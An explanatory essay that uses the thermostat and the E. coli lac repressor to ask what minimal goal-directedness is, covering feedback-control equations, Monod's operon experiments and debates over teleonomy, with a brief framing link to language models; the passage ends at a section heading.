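# Goals in thermostats and the lac repressor: minimal senses of goal-directedness and whether they apply to language models

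## How does a thermostat work, and why say that it has a goal?

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by controlling a heater. The lac repressor is a protein that keeps the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from making lactose-digesting enzymes when there is no lactose. Both regulators have very few parts, which makes them useful test cases for what it takes to have a goal. A goal-directed system tends towards some outcome in a way that counts as aiming at it, and philosophers, biologists and engineers disagree about what makes a tendency count. On some accounts, only a creature with desires can have a goal, while on others, something much simpler than an animal can have one in a minimal sense. The same disagreement now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which have no bodies or appetites but often produce text that looks like the pursuit of a goal.

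Some people think a thermostat plainly aims at a temperature, while others think it plainly wants nothing. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, call a home thermostat an agent and list "a temperature setting" as a possible goal, along with survival and profit. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a paper on why organisms differ from computers, gives a reason for the second view. It argues that motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, so a system that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act. A thermostat can break, but a cold room does not harm it.

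### The loop

In older wall-mounted thermostats, the sensor is a bimetallic strip, made of two thin strips of different metals welded together. The metals expand by different amounts when they warm, so the strip bends more as the air gets warmer. The dial determines how far the strip has to bend to open an electrical contact. The temperature at which the contact opens is the set point, the value that a control system holds or returns to. When the room is colder than the set point, the contact closes and the heater runs. This warms the air, and so the strip, until the strip bends far enough to open the contact again. The position of the strip is what compares the actual temperature with the chosen one. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that such a device needs no internal number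 for the temperature.

Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because the system's output changes what it senses next. It also uses negative feedback, in which a deviation from the set point causes a change that reduces the deviation. A heater on a timer is an open loop. It may warm the room to the right temperature, but the temperature has no effect on what the heater does.

A little arithmetic shows what the feedback buys. Treat the room as a single store of heat, which Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, accept as a sufficient model when one variable captures all the stored energy. Then

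$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = k(T_{out} - T) + P$$

where $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{out}$ the temperature outside, $P$ the heater's power and $C$ the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. The constant $k$ measures how leaky the room is. Let it be 200 W/K, so that the room loses 200 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors.

Suppose the heater runs at a constant 4 kW. The temperature stops changing when the room loses heat at the same rate, which happens when the room is 20 degrees warmer than the outdoors. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature drops to -10 °C, the room also cools by 10 degrees, to 10 °C.

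Now let a thermostat set the power in proportion to the error, meaning the gap between the set point and the actual temperature: $P = K(T_{set} - T)$, with $K$ = 1,800 W/K and a set point of 20 °C. Putting $dT/dt = 0$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{k\,T_{out} + K\,T_{set}}{k + K}$$

which is a weighted average of the outdoor temperature and the set point, with nine times as much weight on the set point. At 0 °C outside the room settles at 18 °C, where the heater supplies 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 W and the room loses the same amount. At -10 °C outside it settles at 17 °C, with the heater at 5,400 W. A fall of ten degrees outdoors now costs the room one degree. Nothing in the thermostat measures the weather. It responds only to the effect of the weather on the room, and it would respond in the same way to an open window.

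Under this rule, though, the room can't reach 20 °C. At 20 °C the error would be zero, so the power would be zero and the room would start to cool. *Types of Feedback Control*, a physics teaching page from the University of Exeter, explains that some error has to remain to keep the heater going. A larger gain $K$ shrinks the error (at 19,800 W/K the room would reach 19.8 °C on the milder day), but real heaters and sensors respond with a delay, so a high gain makes the temperature overshoot and swing. In Åström and Murray's example of a process with three successive lags, raising the gain from 1 to 2 to 5 cuts the remaining error from 50% to 33% to 17%, but at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

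Integral control gets rid of the error by another route. The controller keeps a running total of past error and adds power in proportion to that total:

$$P = K(T_{set} - T) + K_I \int (T_{set} - T)\,dt$$

Suppose the room stayed at 18 °C under this rule. The error would remain at two degrees, so the total would keep growing and the power would keep rising, and the room could not stay at 18 °C. The same is true of every steady temperature except 20 °C. When the room settles at 20 °C, the error is zero and the total stops changing. The total is then the right size to deliver the power the room needs, which is 4,000 W on the milder day and 6,000 W on the colder one. Åström and Murray prove this in general, and they note that the proof does not require a linear process, though it does assume that the system settles.

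According to the University of Exeter page, almost all household thermostats instead use on-off control, with full power below the set point and none above it. The heater switches on and off at slightly different temperatures, a gap called hysteresis, so that noise near the set point does not keep switching it. The temperature then cycles around the set point instead of settling, and it swings by more than the hysteresis because a hot heating element keeps giving out heat after the current stops. The average power still adjusts to the weather. With an 8 kW heater, the room in the example would need heating about half the time at 0 °C outside and about three-quarters of the time at -10 °C.

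A thermostat can control the temperature only within limits, because a heater can add heat but not remove it, and has a maximum output. If the proportional thermostat had only a 5 kW heater, at -10 °C outside the heater would run at full power and the room would cool to 15 °C. Åström and Murray describe a system in this condition as running in open loop, because the error remains but a change in it no longer changes the power.

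### Where would the goal be?

If a thermostat has a goal, that goal depends on more than the dial. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 changes the temperature the room moves toward and nothing else about the system, but only because other parts respond to the dial's position.

The bimetallic strip is a worse candidate for having a goal than the whole thermostat. In *Teleology*, a short philosophical book on ends and goals, Tugby writes that the strip's function is to gauge temperature, while the thermostat is "arguably" goal-directed. The function and the goal-directedness can separate when something breaks. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thermometer stuck at 67 °F in a house where the heater comes on below 70 °F. The heater keeps running, and nothing in the device detects that the reading should have changed by now.

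That failure makes the whole loop seem like the better answer, because correcting a disturbance takes every part of it, including the room, whose air carries the heater's effect back to the sensor. If the loop has the goal, then strictly speaking the goal belongs to the heating system and the room together, not to the box on the wall. Biologists face the same problem with organs and genes. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, warn against attributing a goal to a part when it belongs only to the larger whole. Where the whole ends is not obvious either. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use the thermostat to illustrate that an observer can draw the boundary of the same device in several ways.

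Perhaps only the person using the thermostat has a goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an office heating system this way: some entity has the goal of keeping the building within two degrees of 20 °C, and the thermostat and heating are its means of doing so. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws a related contrast between machines and living things. An outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas an organism's own organisation generates its most basic goal, which is to stay viable. This view clearly has some merit, since the engineer who designed the thermostat predicted what would happen when the heater came on, and the thermostat contains no such prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction between Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, and its builders. The builders wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and become famous, while the machine searched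 through chess moves, and it would be a mistake to say that Deep Blue wanted its builders to be famous.

But the system can hold a temperature that the householder doesn't want. If a householder who wants 20 °C accidentally knocks the dial to 23, the system will heat the room to 23 °C and keep it there even with a window open. The householder's wish explains why the house has a thermostat, but not why the room stays at 23 °C. So the wish can't fully explain what the system tends towards, even if it turns out to be the only thing in the house that deserves to be called a goal.

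It is harder to say what goal a proportional thermostat has, because with its dial set to 20 °C, the room may settle at 18 °C one day and 17 °C another. If the goal is whatever temperature the room settles at, it changes with the weather. If the goal is 20 °C, the system never reaches it. Plenty of people have goals they never reach, but then something other than the final temperature must determine what the goal is. The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a more general point in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022): what a process does leaves its goal heavily underdetermined, and a process can be directed at something that no longer exists, as when a salmon heads home to a stream that has dried up.

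### Goal, function, purpose and desire

Some of the confusion comes from treating four words as if they meant the same thing. A thing's function is what it is for. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Plenty of things have functions without having goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

A behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, about freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, which Wright calls its goal. He thought its function was to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but the goal and the function would still differ. Similarly, the goal of a frost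 thermostat in a garage is to keep the air above, say, 5 °C, and its function is to stop the pipes from bursting. If the owner removes the pipes, the thermostat will regulate the temperature as before, even though there are no pipes to protect.

The ideas of function and goal may still depend on each other. Tugby defends a theory on which a thing performs a function if and only if it contributes to a goal of some system. Anyone who accepts that theory and says the bimetallic strip has a function has to say whose goal it serves. The obvious options are the thermostat's goal and the householder's.

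"Purpose" has the least settled meaning of the four words. In ordinary speech, the purpose of a device is its function. Levin and Resnik reserve the word for the goals of an agent that can think about having goals, whereas in 1943 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, defined purposeful behaviour by negative feedback.

A desire is a state of mind. The householder desires warmth and can be disappointed. People who say that a thermostat wants nothing mean that it has no desires, and they are surely right. People who call it goal-directed usually mean that it has a goal in some sense that doesn't involve desire. Both groups can be right, provided that someone can explain what a goal without a desire is.

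### Three uses of the word in biology

Biologists already speak of goals where they do not mean desires, though they do not all mean the same thing. Okasha separates three contexts.

In the mid-twentieth century, there was a debate about the apparent purposiveness of living things. Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to biology in 1958, during this debate, for end-directed organisation that involves no foresight. Writers in the debate applied the term "goal-directed" to the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the regulation of body temperature, the salmon's return to its stream and, in some cases, the working of man-made devices. Okasha doubts that such a mixed collection forms a natural kind. Learning how a salamander regrows a limb reveals nothing about how a salmon finds its way home, and the examples may have in common only that human observers see something like deliberate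 aiming in each of them.

Researchers on animal behaviour use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. An insect flying towards a light counts as goal-directed in the older debate, but these researchers use it as a standard example of behaviour that is not. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat presses anyway, the pressing is only a habit. In the second, the rat must be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Okasha finds the second test too demanding. If someone turns down a thermostat's dial, the heater stops at once, which looks a little like passing the first test. But the thermostat fails the second, because if someone rewires its switch to start an air conditioner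 instead of the heater, it will go on cooling a cold room indefinitely.

The remaining context is evolutionary biology, where biologists often explain a trait by treating the organism as a rational agent pursuing survival and offspring. For example, they might say that female rats kill their malformed young because they know the young will die and don't want to waste resources on them. "Goal" here means the behaviour's evolutionary function, so the explanation doesn't require rats to reason this way. Okasha thinks this practice is useful as long as an organism's traits serve the same goal, and misleading otherwise. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs to the tip of a grass blade every evening, where a sheep may eat it. This behaviour benefits the parasite, and a biologist who treated the infected ant as a single agent with a single goal would not understand it.

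So the claim that a thermostat has a goal is arguable in the older debate and false in the study of animal behaviour. It does not literally apply in the evolutionary context, because thermostats do not reproduce, although engineers often speak in a similar way when they describe a device as if it were trying to do what its designer wanted.

### Loose accounts and strict ones

A permissive sense of "goal" is hard to limit. Abel and colleagues say that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. Their examples include a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°, and a rock, which could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill or even of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also cite a result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always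 zero. Behaviour alone is therefore never enough to identify a goal. An observer needs another principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the description should be useful, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong. On the day when it is 0 °C outside, the heater stuck at 4 kW keeps the room at 20 °C, and someone who looked only at the room's temperature that day could not tell it from a thermostat with integral control. On the colder day, the room with the stuck heater is at 10 °C while the room with the thermostat is still at 20 °C, so a disturbance reveals a real difference between them. Levin and Resnik rely on this kind of difference when they require persistence (continuing towards an outcome despite difficulties) and plasticity (being able to reach it from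 different starting points). Their criteria include the thermostat but exclude a chunk of granite.

Yet resistance to disturbance does not separate systems with goals from those without very well either. Consider a room with no heater and no thermostat, between flats whose owners keep them at 20 °C, with party walls that conduct 1,800 W/K. Heat flows in at a rate of 1,800 × (20 − $T$), which is the equation of the proportional thermostat. This room too settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 17 °C when it is -10 °C, with no sensor, dial or switch. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* excludes a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit by saying that a goal state is far from equilibrium and takes active intervention, and hence a continuing supply of energy, to reach and maintain. The room gets a continuing supply of energy from the neighbours' boilers,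 so only the words "active intervention" could exclude it, and they are about as hard to define as "goal".

Stricter conditions for having a goal exclude the rock and the room, but they soon exclude too much. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the thermostat, which "carries a setpoint and little else", is not an agent because it compares temperatures without appraising their significance and cannot revise what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares call a thermostat's behaviour "wantlike", but say that it doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn. If having a goal required all of these, some animals might not qualify. Their own example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow and goes in to inspect before pulling the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the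 inspection, the wasp fetched it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported forty repetitions, although a wasp from another colony learned after two or three.

Some even stricter criteria exclude every bacterium, because they require a goal to be represented and hold that only creatures with nervous systems can represent one. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that beliefs and desires require language, and Okasha notes that this would mean no non-human animal could act on them. At the opposite extreme, Okasha finds writers who call plants intelligent and say that single cells have knowledge of their surroundings.

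Any account of goals risks being so loose that almost everything has them, or so strict that bacteria and simple animals may not. Bourrat and Barron try to avoid this problem by setting aside the question of representation, which is still disputed for a bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient. They ask instead whether a thing can maintain itself and reproduce when moved about within its normal environment. Free-living cells and most organisms can, so they are candidates for having goals. A gene or a heart cannot, because it has to be in the right place in something larger. They limit their proposal to biology, but a thermostat would also fail the test. The only goals the proposal covers are survival and reproduction, so it offers no way to say that a system aims at 20 °C. An *E. coli* cell passes the test, but a single protein inside it does not, however well it regulates.

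## What does the lac repressor do, and what could its goal be?

*E. coli* grows well on glucose, but it can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk. To do so, it needs two proteins that are of little use to it otherwise. Galactoside permease, in the cell membrane, brings lactose into the cell, and the enzyme β-galactosidase cuts it into glucose and galactose. A cell without lactose contains only a few molecules of each protein. Within minutes of lactose arriving, the cell starts making both in quantity, and at full speed it makes β-galactosidase about a thousand times as fast as before.

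The French biologist Jacques Monod came across this kind of change by accident in 1940, while growing bacteria on pairs of sugars. With some pairs, the culture grew, stopped completely and then grew again. When the two sugars are glucose and lactose, the cells use up the glucose first, then pause while they make the enzymes they need to use lactose. Monod (1965) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, that he showed the result to his colleague André Lwoff, who suggested that it might have something to do with "enzyme adaptation", which Monod had never heard of. He spent the next 25 years working out how a sugar could cause a cell to make the enzyme for that sugar.

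### The parts of the switch

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies the gene into RNA, and the cell then uses the copy to make the protein. The genes for β-galactosidase and the permease lie side by side with a gene for a third protein, whose use to the cell was still unknown when Monod gave his lecture. RNA polymerase copies all three in one run. Biologists call such a group of genes, together with the DNA that controls it, an operon.

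The lac repressor binds to the operator, a short stretch of DNA close to the point where copying starts. While it is bound, RNA polymerase cannot copy the genes. The repressor also has a site for a small molecule called the inducer. When an inducer binds there, the repressor changes shape and binds the operator much less tightly.

The natural inducer is allolactose, a rearranged form of lactose. β-galactosidase turns lactose into allolactose as a side reaction, so a cell needs some of the enzyme before lactose can cause it to make more. It also needs some permease to let the lactose in. The cell has a little of both because the repressor doesn't shut the genes off completely.

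Glucose also affects these genes, but not by binding to the repressor, which has no site for it. When glucose is scarce, the cell builds up a small molecule called cyclic AMP, which binds to another protein, CRP. The pair attaches to the DNA next to the operon and helps RNA polymerase start transcription. When glucose is plentiful, there is little cyclic AMP, and taking up glucose also keeps lactose out by hindering the permease. The operon is therefore fully active only when there is lactose and no glucose.

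Monod and his colleagues worked out the repressor's role without isolating it. Monod did the decisive experiment with Arthur Pardee and François Jacob, using bacterial mating. A male cell injects its chromosome into a female but passes on almost none of its other contents. They injected working copies of the enzyme gene and of a regulatory gene, called *i*, into cells that had neither. The recipients began to make the enzyme almost at once and at the full rate, with no inducer present, but production later tailed off. Buc (2015), in *A faith in the coherence of the living world*, describes two controls. In the reverse cross, where the recipient already had a working *i* gene, no enzyme appeared. In the original cross, production did not decline if the experimenters had added an inducer to the culture beforehand.

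The *i* gene must therefore produce something that accumulates in the cell and blocks the enzyme gene. The inducer works by "inhibiting an inhibitor", as Monod put it. He and his colleague Melvin Cohn had earlier joked about this possibility, calling it the "theory of double bluff", and he regretted not taking it seriously sooner.

Mutants confirmed that the repressor does two separable jobs. Some mutants make the enzymes all the time because their repressor cannot bind the operator. In others, the repressor still binds the operator but not the inducer, so the cells can't use lactose, however much of it surrounds them. Monod's group isolated two mutants of this second kind, and Suzanne Bourgeois later found about twenty more.

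### How much of the time are the genes free?

The repressor does not sit on the operator permanently. It falls off and another takes its place, and the balance between binding and falling off determines how often the genes are open. Let $R$ be the concentration of active repressor, meaning repressor without an inducer attached, and let $K$ be the concentration at which half of the operators are occupied. At equilibrium the ratio of occupied to free operators is $R/K$, so

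$$\text{share of operators that are free} = \frac{1}{1 + R/K}$$

If $R/K$ is 1,000 in a cell without lactose, 1 operator in 1,001 is free, or about 0.1%. In a single cell with one copy of the operon, the operator is free for about a minute and a half each day, which causes the leak. If the inducer then cuts the active repressor a thousandfold, $R/K$ falls to 1 and the operator is free half the time. Another tenfold cut would raise the share to 91%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out the real repressor's ability to bind two stretches of DNA at once. But the numbers show how a change in the amount of one small molecule can have a several-hundredfold effect on a gene.

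Unlike the thermostat's equation, this formula contains no set point. $K$ determines how much repressor it takes to block the gene, but the cell does not adjust its repressor to bring $R$ towards $K$. The repressor's affinity for the inducer is more like a threshold, since it determines how much inducer it takes to open the genes. But only a mutation can change that affinity, so the repressor has no equivalent of a thermostat's dial. Taken alone, it is a conditional switch that leaves the genes open if there is enough inducer and shuts them if there isn't.

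### What binds is not always food

Chemical evidence indicates that the cell has separate machinery for detecting and digesting lactose. Monod had expected the same machinery to do both, and he admitted that he tried to rescue that idea until 1957. His group made or obtained dozens of molecules similar to lactose and tested whether β-galactosidase could cut each one and whether each one caused cells to make the enzyme. According to Buc, there was no correlation at all between the two properties. The lecture gives five examples.

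| Molecule | Does the enzyme cut it? | Does it induce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lactose | Yes | No |
| Methyl galactoside | Weakly | Yes |
| Methyl thiogalactoside (TMG) | No | Yes, powerfully |
| Phenyl galactoside | Yes, very well | No |
| Phenyl thiogalactoside | No | No, and it counteracts inducers |

The entry for lactose is the strangest, because lactose does lead cells to make the enzyme. The explanation is that lactose has to become allolactose before the repressor responds, as Alan Jobe and Suzanne Bourgeois showed in 1972.

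Monod called TMG a gratuitous inducer, meaning one that switches on the genes without being food for the cell. The best-known gratuitous inducer today is IPTG, a synthetic molecule with a sulphur atom where a natural galactoside has oxygen. β-galactosidase can't cut the sulphur bond, so IPTG stays in the cell and keeps the genes on. Molecular biologists routinely use it to switch on genes they have placed under the control of a lac operator. A bacterium in a flask with IPTG and no lactose makes large amounts of β-galactosidase, though it has no lactose to digest. Whether that response is a mistake depends on whether the repressor represents lactose, which is a question for later.

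The inducer and the operator bind to different parts of the repressor, and each affects the other only by changing the protein's shape. Monod and his colleagues called such effects allosteric. Because the link is indirect, there is no chemical reason why a given signal should control a given gene. Monod concluded from this gratuity that evolution could in principle connect any molecule to any process by altering a protein, and he thought that a cell's control networks could not have arisen otherwise. He also saw the danger in an idea that could explain anything, and agreed with a friend who called it the most decadent theory in biology.

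The link in a thermostat is arbitrary in the same way. A bent strip of metal doesn't resemble a warm room, and an electrician could wire the same strip to a fan or a bell. In both systems, the signal also supplies almost none of the energy for what follows. A slight movement of the strip turns on kilowatts of heating, and a few inducer molecules set off the synthesis of three proteins without being chemically changed themselves.

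### Two loops

The repressor might still be part of a system that regulates something, even though it has no set point of its own. The proteins it controls affect the amount of inducer in the cell, and therefore the repressor itself, in two opposite ways.

The permease gives positive feedback. More inducer in the cell means more permease, which brings in more inducer. A simple model shows what follows from this. Let $x$ be the amount of inducer inside the cell and $y$ the amount of permease, in convenient units, and suppose that when things have settled

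$$y = 0.01 + \frac{x^2}{1 + x^2}, \qquad x = b\,y$$

The 0.01 is the leak, and the square is there because it takes more than one inducer molecule to disable a repressor fully. The number $b$ increases with the amount of inducer outside the cell. If $b$ is 3, three values of $x$ satisfy both equations: about 0.03, 0.34 and 2.7. The middle one is unstable. A cell with slightly less inducer than 0.34 imports too little to replace what it loses and drops to 0.03, while a cell with slightly more climbs to 2.7 and ends up with about 80 times as much permease. Two genetically identical cells in the same medium can therefore settle in different states, depending on how much inducer they started with. The low state disappears when $b$ rises above about 5, so every cell switches on, and the high state disappears when $b$ falls below about 2, so every cell switches off.

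Digestion gives negative feedback because β-galactosidase breaks down both lactose and allolactose, so as the enzyme builds up, it removes the signal that led the cell to make it. Once the lactose outside has run out, the enzyme clears what remains inside and the repressor binds to the DNA again. But Monod's group found that β-galactosidase is entirely stable in growing cells, so surplus enzyme is only diluted as the cells divide, and a thousandfold excess takes about ten divisions to bring back down. A heating system has the same limitation, since the thermostat can turn off the heater but can't cool the room.

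Both loops operate with lactose, but the digestion loop is missing with the gratuitous inducers TMG and IPTG, which makes them convenient for studying the permease loop separately.

Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner did this in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon* (1957). They grew *E. coli* in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a culture growing steadily by constantly replacing some of its medium, and added low concentrations of TMG. The amount of enzyme in the culture rose slowly over many generations. They showed that individual cells made the enzyme either at the full rate or hardly at all, so the rise came from a growing share of cells switching on rather than from every cell gradually making more. They also found that a culture's state depended on its past at TMG concentrations that were too low to switch on new cells but high enough to keep cells on that had already switched.

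Monod was interested in this because it looked like the inheritance of an acquired characteristic. In 1959 he discussed it as "cellular memory" in a book he never published. *Enzymatic cybernetics* (Gayon, 2015), a study of the manuscript, reports that Monod cited a case in which the effect lasted for more than 250 generations. He explained that daughter cells inherit permease molecules from their mother, and these bring in enough inducer to keep the genes on, so no new kind of heredity was needed.

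Nearly half a century later, Ertugrul Ozbudak and colleagues could examine individual cells. For *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), they put the gene for a green fluorescent protein under the control of a lac promoter, the DNA where copying starts, so that a cell glowed when its lac genes were on. They grew some cultures that started with all the cells off, and others that started with all the cells on, in various concentrations of TMG. After 20 hours at 18 micromolar, a culture that had started off contained two distinct groups of cells, one more than a hundred times as bright as the other. Switching on all the cells that had started off required a concentration above 30 micromolar, while switching off the cells that had started on required one below 3. Between those concentrations, a cell's state depended on its history, as in the model.

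But when the same group used lactose instead of TMG, they did not find two stable states. This is probably because an enzyme in the cell breaks down the inducer, which counteracts the runaway import that keeps the cell switched on. The two stable states therefore appear most clearly with molecules that *E. coli* cannot digest, so experiments with TMG are weak evidence about what the operon does for a cell in a gut full of milk.

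The system does not seem to hold even the amount of lactose in the cell steady. The digestion loop reduces it, the permease loop increases it, and the result depends on how much lactose is outside. A thermostat's error is the distance from a chosen temperature, but the cell has no chosen amount of lactose from which to measure an error.

### Costs and benefits

Even if the system doesn't hold anything steady, it may produce the right amount of enzyme for the circumstances. Erez Dekel and Uri Alon tested a version of this idea in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein* (2005). They separately measured how much the lac proteins burden the cell and how much they benefit it.

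To measure the cost, they used IPTG to make cells produce the proteins without any lactose, in a medium with another source of food. At full production the cells grew about 4.5% more slowly. To measure the benefit, they kept the genes fully on with IPTG and varied the lactose. With plenty of lactose, the proteins raised the growth rate by about 17% before the cost. Putting the two together gave them a formula for the net effect on growth, which with their measured values is roughly

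$$0.17\,Z\,\frac{L}{L + 0.4} \;-\; \frac{0.02\,Z}{1 - Z/1.8}$$

Here $Z$ is the amount of lac protein, where 1 is the ordinary fully induced amount, and $L$ is the lactose concentration in millimolar. The benefit grows in proportion to $Z$, but the burden of making the protein grows faster, because the more machinery a cell uses for one protein, the less it has for all the others. So each lactose concentration has a best value of $Z$. The best value is zero below about 0.05 millimolar, about 0.7 at 0.2 millimolar, very close to 1 at 0.6 millimolar, and about 1.16 at 5 millimolar.

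Dekel and Alon then let bacteria evolve in parallel cultures at different lactose concentrations, from zero to 5 millimolar. Each day they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where it grew for between six and seven generations. Within about 500 generations, production had evolved close to the predicted amounts. It rose at high lactose, fell at low lactose, and was lost in cultures without lactose.

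This is good evidence that selection can tune the amount of lac protein for growth, but not that the repressor does. The medium always contained IPTG, which kept the genes on regardless of the lactose level. The amount of protein a fully induced cell makes changed because mutations arose and the faster-growing mutants spread. No individual cell adjusted its own production to the optimum, whereas a thermostat returns a single room to its set temperature within hours.

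The same figures show why a repressor is useful when the lactose supply varies. A cell with its lac genes always on gains about 12.5% when lactose is plentiful and loses 4.5% when there is none. A cell with its lac genes always off neither gains nor loses. The first does better if lactose is around more than about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the second does. A cell with a working repressor does better than either, apart from the small losses from making the repressor and responding late. This advantage would disappear in a constant environment.

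### Why Monod and Jacob called such mechanisms teleonomic

Monod disliked explanations in terms of purpose. In lectures at Harvard in 1958, he said that a biologist's philosophical aim is to prove that organisms are "completely absurd creatures which know only how to obey blind laws". *The "Genetic Program"* (Peluffo, 2015), which draws on the Pasteur Institute's archives, connects this remark with Monod's lifelong wish to do for biology what Galileo had done for physics, where inertia replaced the will as the explanation of how planets move.

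Even so, Monod needed a way to talk about mechanisms that obviously did something useful. In the summer of 1959 he dictated a 180-page manuscript on enzymes and their control in three weeks, titled *Cybernétique enzymatique*. According to Gayon, the word "cybernetics" occurs only once in the text, where Monod apologises for its "alarming journalistic resonances", although the manuscript is full of related terms such as information, regulation and feedback. Discoveries in the next two years made the book out of date.

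Monod and Jacob published their long paper on the operon in June 1961, and it did not discuss purpose. That summer they gave the closing address at a conference at Cold Spring Harbor. The printed version, *General Conclusions* (Monod and Jacob, 1961), had the subtitle "Teleonomic Mechanisms in Cellular Metabolism, Growth, and Differentiation". Peluffo suggests that they left purpose out of the operon paper to keep established results apart from philosophy. It is unclear who gave them the word "teleonomic". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later said that he did, but Peluffo found no archival trace of a meeting between them before that summer.

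The address contained diagrams of five imaginary circuits, built from elements that block the production of an enzyme, as the lac repressor does, or block an enzyme's activity. As Buc explains, Monod and Jacob thought that such circuits could in principle account for any type of differentiation, the process by which cells with the same genes become, say, nerve or muscle.

In his popular book *Chance and Necessity* (1970), Monod called the idea "microscopic cybernetics". He claimed that a cell is a control system made of molecules, in which allosteric proteins work like electronic relays, and that the proteins' structure fully explains their apparent sense of purpose. Keller (2015), in *Doing justice to allosteric regulation*, compares Monod's proteins with the thermostat. Both are end-directed only because of how they are built. An engineer builds the thermostat, while the protein's structure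 comes from DNA shaped by natural selection.

Keller objects that an allosteric protein's shape depends on its surroundings as well as its DNA, since the shape changes when something binds to the protein, and that Monod played this down by writing of "a small number of discrete states". The objection does not seem very damaging for the lac repressor. Its amino acid sequence determines which shapes it can take and what makes it switch between them, while whether an inducer is present determines which shape it is in. Similarly, a thermostat's construction determines how far the strip bends at each temperature, but not what the temperature is.

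A more serious problem is that biologists have used "teleonomic" in different senses, as Dresow and Love (2023) show in *Teleonomy*. For Monod, an organism's basic project is to pass on the information characteristic of its species to the next generation, and any structure or activity that contributes to this is teleonomic, even a motionless piece of anatomy. Mayr objected that this made teleonomy the same as adaptation. If Mayr is right, the lac repressor is certainly teleonomic, but so is the cell wall. Calling the repressor teleonomic would then mean that it has a function, without settling whether it has a goal.

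Working biologists do not seem to have worried much about this. Manier (1970), in *Functionalism and the Negative Feedback Model in Biology*, found that molecular biologists switched between functional and plain causal descriptions "with considerable indifference", especially when writing about the operon.

### Which goal, and whose?

Someone who thinks that the lac repressor has a goal could mean at least four things. The most literal is that it aims to block the genes, which it does most of the time in a cell without lactose, and which its name suggests. But mutant repressors that cannot bind an inducer block the genes far more reliably, and they leave the cell unable to use lactose. If blocking were the goal, these mutants would be the best repressors, and the normal one would fail whenever lactose caused it to release the DNA.

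Another candidate goal is to match the amount of enzyme to the amount of lactose. This fits the normal repressor better, and it explains what is wrong with the mutants. It fits less well with IPTG, which turns on the genes without lactose, or with Ozbudak's cultures, where cells in the same medium made amounts of protein that differed a hundredfold. A defender of this goal can reply that IPTG is not part of a bacterium's normal surroundings, and that a thermostat also lets the room get cold if someone holds a match under its sensor.

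A third possibility is that the goal could be saving resources, and Dekel and Alon's 4.5% is evidence that there is something to save. Like blocking, though, saving can't be the whole goal, because a cell would save the most by never making the enzyme. Saving only makes sense as part of a wider goal such as growth, which explains both why the genes are shut without lactose and why they open with it. Jacob went further and called reproduction "a goal for each organism". But growth is a weak candidate for the repressor's own goal, because the repressor does not respond to it. In a medium with IPTG and no lactose, the genes stay open even though this slows the cell's growth.

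Which goal we can attribute depends partly on which system we attribute it to. The repressor protein could hardly have growth as a goal, since it does not grow. When Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in the late 1960s, they found that it binds to lac DNA in a test tube and comes off when IPTG is added. It has the same two abilities in the cell, but nothing it does in the tube changes the amount of IPTG, so there is no feedback loop. If the goal is to match the amount of enzyme to the amount of lactose, the better candidate for having it is the operon together with the repressor and the proteins whose production the repressor controls. These form a feedback loop, though only inside a cell that supplies the polymerase, energy and raw materials.

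A goal of growth most naturally belongs to the cell, and the way the cell handles glucose supports attributing that goal to it. When glucose and lactose are both present, the cell makes little β-galactosidase and leaves most of the lactose unused. An operon with the goal of matching enzyme to lactose would fail whenever glucose was present, but a cell with the goal of growing usually grows faster by using up the glucose first.

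## Does correcting for disturbance make a system goal-directed?

A test for having a goal would make it easier to say whether the thermostat, the operon or the cell has one. In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers proposed tests based mainly on behaviour, that is, on what a system tends towards and what it does when something gets in the way. An observer could apply such a test without knowing what the system wants or who built it.

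A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and a pendulum pushed by a gust of wind ends up hanging straight down again. Both seem to pass these tests because they return to the same state after a disturbance, but few people would say that either has a goal.

### Purpose as negative feedback

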